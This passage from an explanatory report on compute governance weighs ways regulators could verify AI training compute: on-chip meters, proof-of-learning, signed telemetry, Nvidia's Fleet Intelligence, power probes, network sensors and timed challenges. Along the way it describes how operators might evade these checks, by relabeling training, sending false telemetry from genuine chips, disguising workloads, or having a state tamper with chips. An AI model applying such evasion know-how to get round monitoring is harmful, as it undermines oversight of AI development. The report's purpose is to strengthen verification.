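Compute thresholds apply to individual models, but an on-chip meter counts all the operations a chip performs. In the reconciliation example, the operator declared 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for one model. Its job records covered 24 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilization come to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. A meter total of that size would not show whether any single model had crossed the threshold.

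With the meter, an official could see at once whether the chips were idle or calculating during the 8.4 million chip-hours that the job records left unexplained, without looking at electricity bills or switch counters. The total would be 3.4 × 10^25 if the chips were idle and 4.6 × 10^25 if they had been calculating at the same rate.

But the meter would not detect training that the operator had relabeled as service to users, because the total would stay the same.

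To divide the total among jobs, the official would need readings at short intervals and a job record listing each job's machines, start and end. With hourly readings, the official could pick out the invented developer's longest June job, which used 960 chips for 272 hours, and find that it took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Monthly totals for each chip would not be enough, because the same chips also ran other jobs.

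Another approach would tie the computation to the model itself. In a method called proof-of-learning, a developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model and notes which data came next. A checker can then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Yonadav Shavit has proposed a version for regulators, which would work roughly like this:

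1. Firmware on the chip saves a snapshot of the model at intervals and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. The chip stores the fingerprint or sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
3. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips.
4. The developer hands over the matching training records, and inspectors check them on a cluster that both sides trust.

The fingerprints would stop the developer from inventing a different training history later. Ansari says this also requires research and development, and Shavit leaves a secure and efficient protocol for the last step to future work.

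### Between ordinary logs and new chips

Some improvements need no new accelerator. They put a copy of the evidence, or the measuring instrument itself, outside the operator's control.

Write-once storage and daily fingerprints protect job records against later changes. A signature would also prove where an entry came from, but the entry can still be false if the operator controls the program that writes it.

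Telemetry would also need signatures. Rahman and Tajdari want the chip to sign its readings with a key held in its hardware and to include a fresh random number each time, so that the operator cannot resubmit old readings. They also call for protected counters and a protected monitoring program. This design would still be simpler than a full meter, but today's monitoring databases do not provide signed readings of this kind.

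**Data sent to the chip's maker.** Nvidia already collects monitoring data from customers through a free service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says a small program on each machine sends GPU and network readings to Nvidia's servers. The program is open source, so customers can check what it sends. An official could compare Nvidia's copy of the readings with the operator's, and this would work whether the developer owns the cluster or rents it.

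On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, will have to install its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to stop smuggling and diversion. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that fail to comply.

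The service offers only part of the protection that Rahman and Tajdari want. Every day, or when the customer asks, each chip signs measurements of its own firmware and settings, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. This shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The signature does not appear to cover power and activity readings, which pass through a program on the operator's machine, so an operator might be able to send false readings for a genuine chip. Nvidia supports the signed check on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

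A regulator would also have to consider Nvidia's own interests. The company would be reporting on its customers, and some customers would not want their chip supplier to know how busy their clusters are. The service does not cover Google's TPUs.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that auditors could own electric-current probes like theirs, so the operator would have no readings to replace. The operator could still try to disguise the work, but the four disguises they tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the invented developer's main June job would have needed between 600,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours instead of 433,920, and the extra hours would show up in other records.

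Inspectors need physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp think continuous on-site monitoring will probably be necessary. They measured one GPU, and putting a probe on every chip in a large cluster would be a serious expense. Inspectors could instead probe a random sample of chips. If an operator were secretly training on 10% of its chips, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The inspectors would have to attach the probes without warning and while the hidden job was running.

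Network sensors could replace the operator's switch counters in the search for large training runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the network card as a natural security boundary. Modern cards have programmable processors, and Amazon already uses network cards to keep its cloud tenants' virtual machines apart. A card trusted by an inspector could record how much data each machine exchanged. It could not count the calculations inside the machine and, like the switch counters, it would miss work such as generating synthetic data.

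**Timed challenges.** *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) checks whether a chip is busy without relying on the telemetry it reports. The checker gives the chip a cryptographic puzzle and times the answer, since a chip running a large job responds at a different speed from an idle one. It can also require the chip to keep a set of data in memory. If other work has pushed the data out, the chip takes noticeably longer to use it.

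This method could help an official test an operator's claim that thousands of chips are idle, but only at the moment of the challenge. It does not count FLOP, and the researchers have not yet defined formal limits that separate busy from idle for each type of chip.

### Existing records now, or hardware that holds?

Regulators can use existing records now, and they have no better choice for chips that companies have already bought. Ansari rates billing records, power monitoring and on-site inspection as deployable today. Bills and job records are also most reliable for the companies the rules currently cover, whose suppliers, customers and employees have no reason to help conceal a training run. Waiting until the early 2030s for on-chip meters would leave several generations of models unchecked.

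In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, IFP, an American think tank that favors hardware-based checks, makes the main objection to relying on these records. It says that without security rooted in the hardware, there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring. Purely mathematical methods, which would let a developer prove a claim about its computation without revealing the details, still require far too much computation to be practical for AI.

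IFP's objection holds for logs that only the operator controls, but it is less persuasive when independent outsiders hold matching records. That safeguard can fail if a government owns the laboratory, the power company and the bank, because their records could all match and still be false.

On-chip metering is the natural answer to that problem, but nobody has shown that it would withstand attacks by a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds "severe, unsolved" security problems with on-chip verification. Designers of high-performance chips apparently do not follow important practices, such as having leading outside experts attack their designs, and they often have to sacrifice speed for security. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors.

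Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A company that wants to avoid reporting would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can stop many of these attacks. A state could open individual chips in a laboratory, but inspectors might later find the damage or notice that chips were missing from a registry. The hardware is therefore more useful than one would expect from its flaws, but only if the state lets inspectors in.

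Ansari therefore recommends using the existing counters in the near term for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The argument for starting that work now is that governments can most easily require a meter while a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Estimates of how long that will last differ widely. One analyst Ansari cites says China's chip manufacturing is generations behind, while another says some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

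An agreement between states would need meters on Chinese accelerators as well as American ones, so China would have to agree to install them and trust the meters on the other side's chips. Petrie and his co-authors accept that fully automatic compliance checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They suggest that operating licenses could require approval from all or most of a group of governments, so that no single country could switch off another's chips.
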